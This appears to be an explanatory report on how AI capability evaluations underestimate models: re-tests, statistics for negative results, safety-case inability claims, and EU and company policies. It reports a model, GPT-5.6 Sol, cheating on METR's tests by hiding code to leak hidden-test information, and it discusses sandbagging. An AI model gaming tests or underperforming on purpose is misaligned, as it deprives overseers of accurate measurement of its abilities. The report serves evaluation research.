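Comparing how scaffolds rank models might not have exposed the problem, because the same model can come first under every scaffold even when all its scores are too low. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that rankings from different scaffolds agree closely on the hardest version of CORE-Bench (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

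Calling a benchmark "solved" is also a narrow claim. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that accuracy does not measure whether agents take shortcuts, how reliable they are, or whether they succeed on different kinds of task.

Re-tests can also change the set of tasks. KernelBench has models write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on AI chips. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, METR removed 43 tasks with its quality filters when it re-tested the benchmark for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). Isolating the effect of elicitation would require rescoring the original answers on only the tasks that METR kept.

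The AI Security Institute also raised scores in its hacking tests by using larger token budgets, and OpenAI raised gpt-oss's scores by fine-tuning it for biology, but each team was improving on its own baseline rather than checking someone else's work.

### Re-tests that found little more

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own scaffolds, and mentions earlier tests with similar results. Palisade also tried a more elaborate method on the few InterCode-CTF puzzles that its agent couldn't solve. At each step, the agent proposed five actions, tried them all and continued from the two most promising. It solved no more puzzles in total than the simpler agent.

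Researchers are probably more likely to publish a re-test that finds a large gain than one that finds none. The well-known cases therefore show that evaluations can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

### The "Frontier Lag" audit

In *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for a related problem, in which papers test an old or weakly elicited model and then draw conclusions about AI in general. They started with 112,303 candidate papers in OpenAlex, an index of research, and used a language model to select the 18,574 that evaluated named models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The language model also extracted details from every abstract and from the 4,766 available full texts.

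The study used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to measure how outdated the tested models were. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. Among the 12,668 papers for which the study could calculate the gap, the median was 10.45 points. The leading score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap corresponds to roughly ten months of progress. The gap also widened by about four points a year.

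About 72% of the full texts described the prompting strategy. Of the texts on models that could use tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had any tools. Only 1.2% of all the full texts reported every setting that applied to their model.

Gringras and Salahshoor also found that, in fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had three faults at once: the model was at least 12 points behind, the elicitation was weak or undisclosed, and the paper made a general claim about AI without a human comparison.

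The gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18% of the full texts give that date. For the rest, the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap from 10.45 points to 14.8, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.8. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap is 3.5 points, or about three months of progress. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so neither 3.5 nor 10.45 is clearly the right figure for the literature as a whole.

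The audit also relies mostly on one language model's reading, which two people checked on 231 papers. An evaluation may have used tools even if the paper doesn't mention them.

A 2025 study of GPT-4 can still measure GPT-4 very well, even though the model is outdated. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. Without rerunning the experiments, nobody can say how many of the negative conclusions would change.

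### Causes and warning signs

Most of the errors in the re-tests had causes that the first team could have found with simple checks:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't reason or try anything out | CyberSecEval 2 | Have an expert attempt some tasks under the same restrictions |
| Runs ended too soon | Agents on InterCode-CTF found flags but had no turns left to submit them | Count the runs that reached a limit |
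| The prompt didn't state the goal | Naptime's buffer overflow tests | Ask someone who has seen only the prompt what counts as success |
| The marking missed successes | CyberSecEval 2, CORE-Bench | Mark a sample of failures by hand |
| The model had one attempt at tasks with checkable answers | GPT-4o on ARC-AGI | Repeat some failed tasks ten times |
| The team used only one scaffold | CORE-Bench | Run some tasks in the developer's own product |

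The best place to start is probably an expert's attempt at the same task. If a security researcher can't find the right input without a debugger, a model's failure to find it without one is weak evidence about the model's ability. This is partly why Glazunov and Brand modelled Naptime on how human researchers work.

The last cause, a mediocre scaffold, is the hardest for the evaluating team to notice. A transcript can show that a run hit a limit, but mistakes caused by the scaffold may look like the model's own.

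### Commissioning a second team

Suppose Heron's developer wants an independent check on the score of 49%, with the danger threshold at 65%. It could proceed as follows:

1. Give the second team the same version of Heron, the same access and at least the same budget as the first. It also needs the development tasks, the marking software and a description of the attackers the test must match.
2. For the first week, withhold the first team's prompts, scaffold and transcripts, so that the second team doesn't inherit its assumptions.
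3. Then hand over everything, including ideas that failed. The second team should first reproduce the original result, as Glazunov and Brand did with Meta's prompt. If it can't, the model, the tasks or the marking may have changed.
4. Allow three more weeks of development, then fix the new protocol.
5. Run both protocols on new, hidden tasks with the same marking and the same number of attempts.

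METR allowed about four weeks for a first evaluation. The CORE-Bench team needed only three days, but Carlini had already supplied the better scaffold.

The developer and both teams should agree in advance what would overturn the first result. The earlier calculation for Heron allowed six points for error, two points a month for new methods and one month to respond. The developer must therefore start responding as soon as the score reaches 65 − 6 − 2 = 57%.

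| Second team's score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 57% or more | The first conclusion no longer holds, and the developer takes precautions at once |
| 50% to 56% | The conclusion holds for now, but the next test comes sooner (at 53%, after two months instead of four) |
| 49% or less | The original schedule stands |

The teams should also compare results task by task, because *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. If the model scores 49% under both protocols but solves 60 of the 100 tasks under at least one of them, an attacker who can check the results could reach 60% by using both, which is above the limit.

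The second team should also run an older model in its new scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, seven models submitted identical answers because the scaffold determined all the important decisions. If the older model scores as well as Heron, the danger may be real, but it comes from the scaffold, and withdrawing Heron wouldn't remove it.

If the second team finds nothing, the value of its work depends on how much its approach differed from the first team's. Suppose a large improvement exists and each team has a 60% chance of finding it. Two independent teams would both miss it 16% of the time, but two teams that always have the same ideas would miss it 40% of the time, as often as one team alone. The developer should therefore choose people with a different background from the first team, such as security researchers to check the work of machine-learning engineers.

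## Reporting upper bounds and negative results

After 50 failed runs, evaluators can calculate how high the success rate might still be, but only for the protocol and tasks they used. If a second team also fails to get Heron to carry out a break-in, its developer will want to announce that Heron can't do it, but the evidence usually supports only a narrower statement of this kind.

### What zero successes rule out

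Suppose Heron has the same probability p of breaking into a simulated company on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For 50 runs, the exact limit is 5.8% and the shortcut gives 6%.

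An attacker who can try often may find even a small success rate useful:

| Failed runs in the test | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

If evaluators make only as many runs as the attacker can make attempts, and every run fails, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is always 95% at the 95% upper limit on the success rate. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 58 times as many runs as the attacker has attempts. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means 5,841 runs, which would cost about $292,000 at $50 per run.

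Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. When testing a model, being thorough mostly means eliciting its capabilities well. Heron would have a different success rate p with a better scaffold, and 50 failures in the old scaffold don't set an upper limit on that rate.

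Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the formula evaluators most often use for error bars gives an error of zero when a model fails every question, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which standard software can calculate. Evaluators should also say whether their upper bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval for 0 successes in 50 runs extends to about 7.1%, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

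Bowyer and colleagues also warn about questions that come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text. If the 50 runs were ten attempts at each of five simulated companies, the evaluators have tested Heron on only five companies. If ten runs are enough to reveal whether Heron can break into a company at all, the upper limit on the share of similar companies it can break into is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

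Testing the stages of an attack separately can give a tighter limit. Suppose a break-in requires two stages, and Heron fails all 50 runs at each, starting the second stage with the first already complete. The limit for the whole attack is then 5.8% × 5.8%, or about 0.3%, with at least 90% confidence that both stage limits hold. This assumes that the stages are independent and that the attacker must start again after any failure.

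For short answers, evaluators can measure probabilities directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when a single sample would almost always be harmless. With one answer per prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk usually comes from a few prompts, so the researchers fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast ten times too low could still miss a serious danger. The method also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts, but a determined attacker will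 adapt their prompts.

### The structure of an inability claim

An inability claim states that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could defend one for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template divides the main claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each:

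1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It does not enable particular kinds of people to carry out particular attacks. For example, it does not make a data analyst with no security training as effective as a junior security professional at attacking a power grid.
3. A set of hacking puzzles is a good stand-in for that attack, with a threshold based on how well such people score.
4. The model scored below the threshold in every relevant set-up.
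5. The evaluators elicited the model's ability as fully as the threat requires, and it did not sandbag.

Developers should begin with the easiest attacks that could cause serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for responding.

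Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are ways a claim could be false despite the evidence for it:

| Claim | Defeater | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the important attacks | Governments keep some attack methods secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| The puzzles are good stand-ins | Evaluators may choose puzzles that the model does badly on | Ask outsiders to check the choice |
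| Elicitation was sufficient | Some attackers have private methods or better training data | Set a cautious threshold |

The elicitation claim seems the weakest. The template supports it with records of the work, independent review, compliance with guidelines such as METR's, and fine-tuning. Apart from fine-tuning, these mostly show how carefully the evaluators worked and give little evidence of what they missed. In the CyberSecEval 2 case, Meta's original set-up failed to elicit most of what GPT-4 Turbo could do on the buffer overflow tasks. A claim of inability based on the original score would have been wrong even if the tasks had been perfect stand-ins and the score accurate.

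The template also assumes, without evidence, that underelicitation has only two main sources, too little effort and sandbagging. But it defines too little effort as falling short of what the attacker could foreseeably manage, so missing a method that nobody foresaw fits neither category. Evaluators in early 2022 could have worked hard on a model that wasn't sandbagging and still missed the gain that "Let's think step by step" later produced. An inability claim therefore needs an allowance for unforeseen methods, such as a safety margin or an expiry date.

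Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that future versions could give each a probability. Suppose four independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, and the elicitation claim is 60% likely. The probability that all five are true is then 49%. Raising the other four to 99% increases this probability to 58%, while raising only the elicitation claim to 80% increases it to 65%. If any claim is false, the argument fails, although the model may still be harmless.

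*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument but notes that such a case might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended mainly on how METR scored such runs:

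| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Excluding these runs avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

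METR considered none of the three figures robust. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and even the interval for the standard estimate extends well past that limit. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would presumably put it ahead of both.

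METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The conclusion therefore depends partly on evidence from the company under review. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

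Repairing and rerunning the tasks would be better than choosing among the three figures. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help.

Cheating affected the result much less in METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025. Counting it as success raised the model's estimated time horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR could therefore give an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This was the 97.5th percentile of projections that combined the uncertainty in the model's score with the past growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. METR judged this too low for an AI system to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against human opposition.

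The report also describes how METR could be wrong. For example, removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, which did not affect the conclusion. The report lists OpenAI's assurances, which METR had not verified, including that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

### A null result from a biology laboratory

A negative result from a test of whether AI helps people can also be easy to overstate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic materials. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind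 and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%).

The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial provided little information about the size of any effect. The risk ratio (the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

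Hong and colleagues used one statistical model to combine the study's five tasks. They estimated that access to the language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was 85.5%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, participants with the language models also reached the step more often than those without. The combined estimate makes better use of the data, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

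The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They wrote in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. This is accurate about the counts, but readers could easily infer that a substantial effect is unlikely, which the interval doesn't support.

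The trial also measured how much help novices got from the models, which may be much less than the models could give. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A more skilled user or a newer model might do better. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a novice outside the trial would first have to set up.

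### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can often find one that gives the answer they want. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) therefore proposes that evaluators register a plan before testing and explain any later changes. When a capability is dangerous, a low score is the flattering result, and the paper points out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to choose flattering tests and measures.

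Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, but later made several changes. For example, they replaced the planned statistical test, which needs more successes than they had, and lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because participants had received too little material. They made both changes before learning which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

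Elicitation is harder to plan because evaluators discover good prompts by trying them. They can leave the development work open and register the rest before running the test set:

- the final protocol and the number of runs
- the rules for cheating, refusals and broken tasks
- the method for calculating the interval
- the score that would change the conclusion

METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it tested Sol, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure after the test. It also published the other two figures, which let readers see how much the result depended on the rule. But a plan fixed in advance can still be poor. The biology trial's plan assumed success rates that were far too high, so the trial was too small.

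### Choosing the words

Similar phrases can make very different claims:

| Wording | What it claims | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron did not break in" | Every run failed | The number of runs, and transcripts showing fair attempts |
| "Heron could not break in under these conditions" | The success rate under this protocol is below a stated limit | Enough independent runs, an interval and a full description of the protocol |
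| "We cannot rule out that Heron could break in" | The evidence leaves the possibility open | The reason, and a probability if possible |
| "Heron cannot break in" | No protocol would work for anyone | More than any test can provide |

"Cannot rule out" is almost always true, so on its own it gives readers little information. METR used the phrase more helpfully when it said it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. Readers then know which events would undermine the conclusion.

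A complete statement for Heron might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3, helpful-only version, filters off |
| Actor represented | Five criminals who can build scaffolds, with $50,000 and one week |
| Access | API with visible reasoning; no fine-tuning, since customers can't fine-tune Heron |
| Methods tried | 12 prompts, four scaffolds and one automatic search, by two teams |
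| Budget | $50 per run, with ten runs at each of 100 simulated companies |
| Result | No break-ins in 1,000 runs |
| Interval | At most 3.0% of similar companies broken into within ten runs (one-sided 95% limit) |
| Known untried improvements | A memory tool released last week; pairing Heron with another company's model |
| Expiry date | In three months, or sooner if a much better method appears |

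The developer could fairly say that such a group is unlikely to break into any given company of this kind with Heron before the expiry date. It could not say that the group would fail at every company it tried, since at the 3.0% limit the group would have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one of 100.

The expiry date matters because the list of untried improvements will grow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other safety-critical industries, a safety case is a "through-life document" that developers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

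### Publishing methods that also help attackers

Readers need to know which methods the evaluators tried. If evaluators keep a powerful new method secret, other teams will continue to report scores that are too low, and nobody outside can check the result. But an attacker can use a new method the same day it is published, and even a negative result can help an attacker if it describes exactly where novices got stuck.

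In the biology trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board. The review seems a sensible precaution, though a board without funders would have been more independent.

Whether to publish an elicitation method should depend on how much it would add to what attackers already have. Publishing a general technique that others have already described, such as giving the model a debugger, adds little risk. A prompt that defeats a particular safeguard should stay private at least until the developer has fixed the weakness, and a training set of dangerous answers should probably stay private permanently. Evaluators can share such material with vetted teams or a government institute, and publish only the type of method, the effort it took and how much it improved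 the model's performance. They should also tell readers that they have withheld something, and whether they or the developer decided to withhold it.

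## What rules and company policies require, and what critics say

Heron's developer chose its own danger threshold, error allowance and date for the next test. Developers of the most capable real models also write their own safety policies. The European Union's code of practice adds minimum standards for companies that sign it, and government institutes have published advice for evaluators.

### The European code

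The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. It defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of abilities and behaviour "that can likely be attained". To reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Such methods include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power per task.

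The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice (the methods that developers accept as the best available), so a signatory can't excuse weak elicitation by showing that its competitors do no better. The code doesn't specify a number of attempts, hours or dollars, so someone has to judge each case. But at a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do and match the scaffolds and tools that the developer uses or is considering for its products.

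Signatories must also keep a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and how accurate similar assessments have been. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

A signatory must update its report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. The report goes to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Six months would be too long for Heron. If new methods add two points a month and the developer needs another month to respond, Heron's score would rise from 49% to 63% before the developer acted. Adding six points for error gives 69%, which is above the danger threshold of 65%. The code also requires an update when better evaluation methods undermine the earlier assessment, so a developer that follows new research would have to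 act sooner, while one that pays little attention to it might wait the full six months.

The AI Office receives much more information than the public. Developers must tell it how they elicited the model's capabilities and how they scored the results, and must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a bug spoils one run in ten, five samples will miss it 59% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more. Developers must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Even then, the summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so outsiders may be unable to judge the elicitation.

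### OpenAI's framework and other company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says its evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary of concern could get from the model. Testers use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They adapt the tests to the adversary's likely access, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. If a model might be sandbagging, the framework suggests finding a way to overcome this or using a cautious upper estimate of its real ability.

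OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and says it allows for the uncertainty, but its framework doesn't specify by how much. The size of the allowance matters because OpenAI's decisions start with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a danger threshold. If the model stays below those scores, OpenAI's safety advisers may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. This is reasonable if the preset scores are low enough to allow for ability the tests missed, but the framework doesn't show whether they are.

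The framework gives OpenAI more discretion than the European code does. OpenAI reassesses its evaluations "as needed" and brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The code calls for outside evaluation unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

Safety policies can also give a company a reason to stop testing before it finds a dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has two danger levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These terms may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

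METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation among the features that companies' policies share, describing it as an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. Such intentions don't specify how much effort is enough. Google DeepMind's researchers, for instance, recommended roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, whereas the European code treats that level as a minimum.

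OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI says the document is its official framework under the Californian law, recording its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and also its public summary under the European code. A developer could describe its protocols accurately and still elicit a model's capabilities poorly, but publishing them at least lets outsiders compare them with the developer's later test reports.

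### Guidance for evaluators

The AI Security Institute wrote a checklist to make its elicitation experiments more consistent. It asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. It also asks them to fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, although trying every one is impossible. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. Its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

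In its early lessons, the institute suggested repeating tests after changes to the product, such as a new tool or fine-tuning service, and after outside advances, such as a new agent framework. It also considered the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

More detailed advice appears in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Its guidance builds on AI 800-2, a document from the American standards agency NIST that calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

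- two to five items for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score

With 100 items, the final set would contain only 20 to 30. If the true success rate is 50%, the result of one run on 25 items will typically be off by about ten points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. A safety evaluator with few items should probably reserve a larger share for the final test, because a ten-point error could hide a dangerous result.

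The network says that scoring rules should be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also says evaluators should record every configuration they tried, including those they discarded, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The guidance focuses on tests of models without elaborate tools and refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents, so it barely covers scaffolds, which made a large difference in the hacking tests.

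The three most detailed documents compare as follows:

| | European code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | International Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | At least state of the art | Best available scaffolds, highest settings, almost no refusals | Depends on the purpose of the test |
| Actor assumed | Relevant attackers, plus the model's expected use | The adversary in OpenAI's description of the threat | For the evaluator to decide |
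| Fine-tuning | Given as an example of a suitable method | Depends on the adversary's access | Concentrates on prompts and settings |
| Margin | Required, but no size given | Allows for uncertainty, but no size given | Asks for error bars on results |
| Re-testing | Every six months for top models, with exceptions, and after important changes | When methods or the product change | No schedule |
| Disclosure | Methods and samples to the AI Office, sometimes a summary to the public | Scope, results and reasoning, sometimes redacted | A record of every configuration tried |

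None of the three defines how much elicitation is enough. METR's stopping rule is more specific, but it also relies on the evaluators' judgement.

### The 2025 critique

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies underestimate their models and usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create biological threats, but didn't explain why these results fell short of that level.

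Other companies also gave too little context. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, but it reported six multiple-choice tests and did not compare the model with people. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on one set of three simulated networks and said only that it generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already broken into two of them.

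Better elicitation alone would not solve this problem. If Heron's developer published the score of 49% but not the threshold of 65%, readers couldn't tell whether a 20-point elicitation gap would change the conclusion.

Stein-Perlman's evidence of poor elicitation varies in strength:

- On part of the machine-learning test RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there may be a good reason for the difference.
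- Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. The change shows how much the scoring rule matters. The higher figure is the better guide to usefulness if people can easily pick out the best attempt, as Stein-Perlman says they often can.
- Google's Project Naptime greatly raised the scores in Meta's hacking tests. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but says that Meta's reasoning was wrong.

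Anthropic had once planned to give its models ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate considerably. By 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks. When discussing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic also said that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, the company cited the model's below-threshold score on that test without mentioning its earlier statement.

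Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked and says public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that serious errors happen, but they are weak evidence that models' abilities are generally much greater than companies report. METR, for instance, compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear gain. But if companies don't disclose enough for outsiders to measure the gap, their reports deserve criticism even if the gap is small.

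Readers of the post disagreed about what the tests showed. One objected that nobody had defined a good evaluation. Another said high thresholds were reasonable because tests don't require the long-term memory and continuous learning that real work does, so a high score overstates a model's usefulness. A third claimed to have used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown security flaws and blamed poor elicitation for the model's cyber results, but gave no details that others could check.

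### What two system cards disclose

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. It found nothing for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI described considerably more:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
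| Attempts and budget | Five attempts in a virology test, flexible token limits in hacking tests | Twelve attempts in hacking tests, several runs at software and machine-learning tasks |
| Tools and scaffolds | Code editor and command line for hacking, tools and scaffolds in weapons tests | Tools for hacking, scaffolds "where relevant" |
| Prompts | Revised after studying failures in weapons tests | Adapted "where relevant" |
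| Refusals | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests | Helpful-only versions "where relevant" |

Both cards partly address Stein-Perlman's criticism. OpenAI, for instance, this time reported several runs at tasks related to AI research. But GPT-5's card doesn't specify which evaluations used special training, scaffolds or improved prompts, so a reader who doubts a result can't tell whether OpenAI tried any of them on that test.

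A card may name a method without showing how much work went into it. Revising prompts, for example, could take an afternoon or a month. The number of attempts is more informative because a reader can calculate its effect. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once 23% of the time in five attempts and 46% in twelve. Google DeepMind reported both the number and length of runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro in machine-learning research tests. The model had either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way.

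The only example of special training that the institute mentions for either Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 is training to remove refusals, which is weak evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do.

Whether such omissions matter depends on what the developer concluded about the model. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it said that Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities in biology but that the smaller Sonnet 4 remained below the level of concern. Better elicitation could only have strengthened the case for caution with Opus 4, but it could have overturned the conclusion about Sonnet 4. In a card, developers should therefore describe elicitation in most detail where they conclude that a model is below a threshold.

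### Developers' reasons, and the turn to safeguards

OpenAI's framework says that reasoning methods let the company improve and release models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A month of elicitation before every minor update would be hard to fit into that schedule. A company could instead spend the month only on models that are a large advance and use quick tests, with a wider margin, for the rest.

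Security is a reason to keep some methods private, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave out the number of attempts or the score that would change its conclusion.

Developers can also assume that a model has a dangerous ability and rely on safeguards, instead of trying to prove that it lacks the ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, partly because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in September, in *Path to Astra*, that it was. It concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

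Stein-Perlman had doubted that test results would much affect companies' safeguards or release decisions. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence against this, since the company acted before it was sure and then reached the conclusion that brought the heaviest obligations. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so the test results were not its only reason to act.

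Safeguards also take computing power and time. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing releases, and that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

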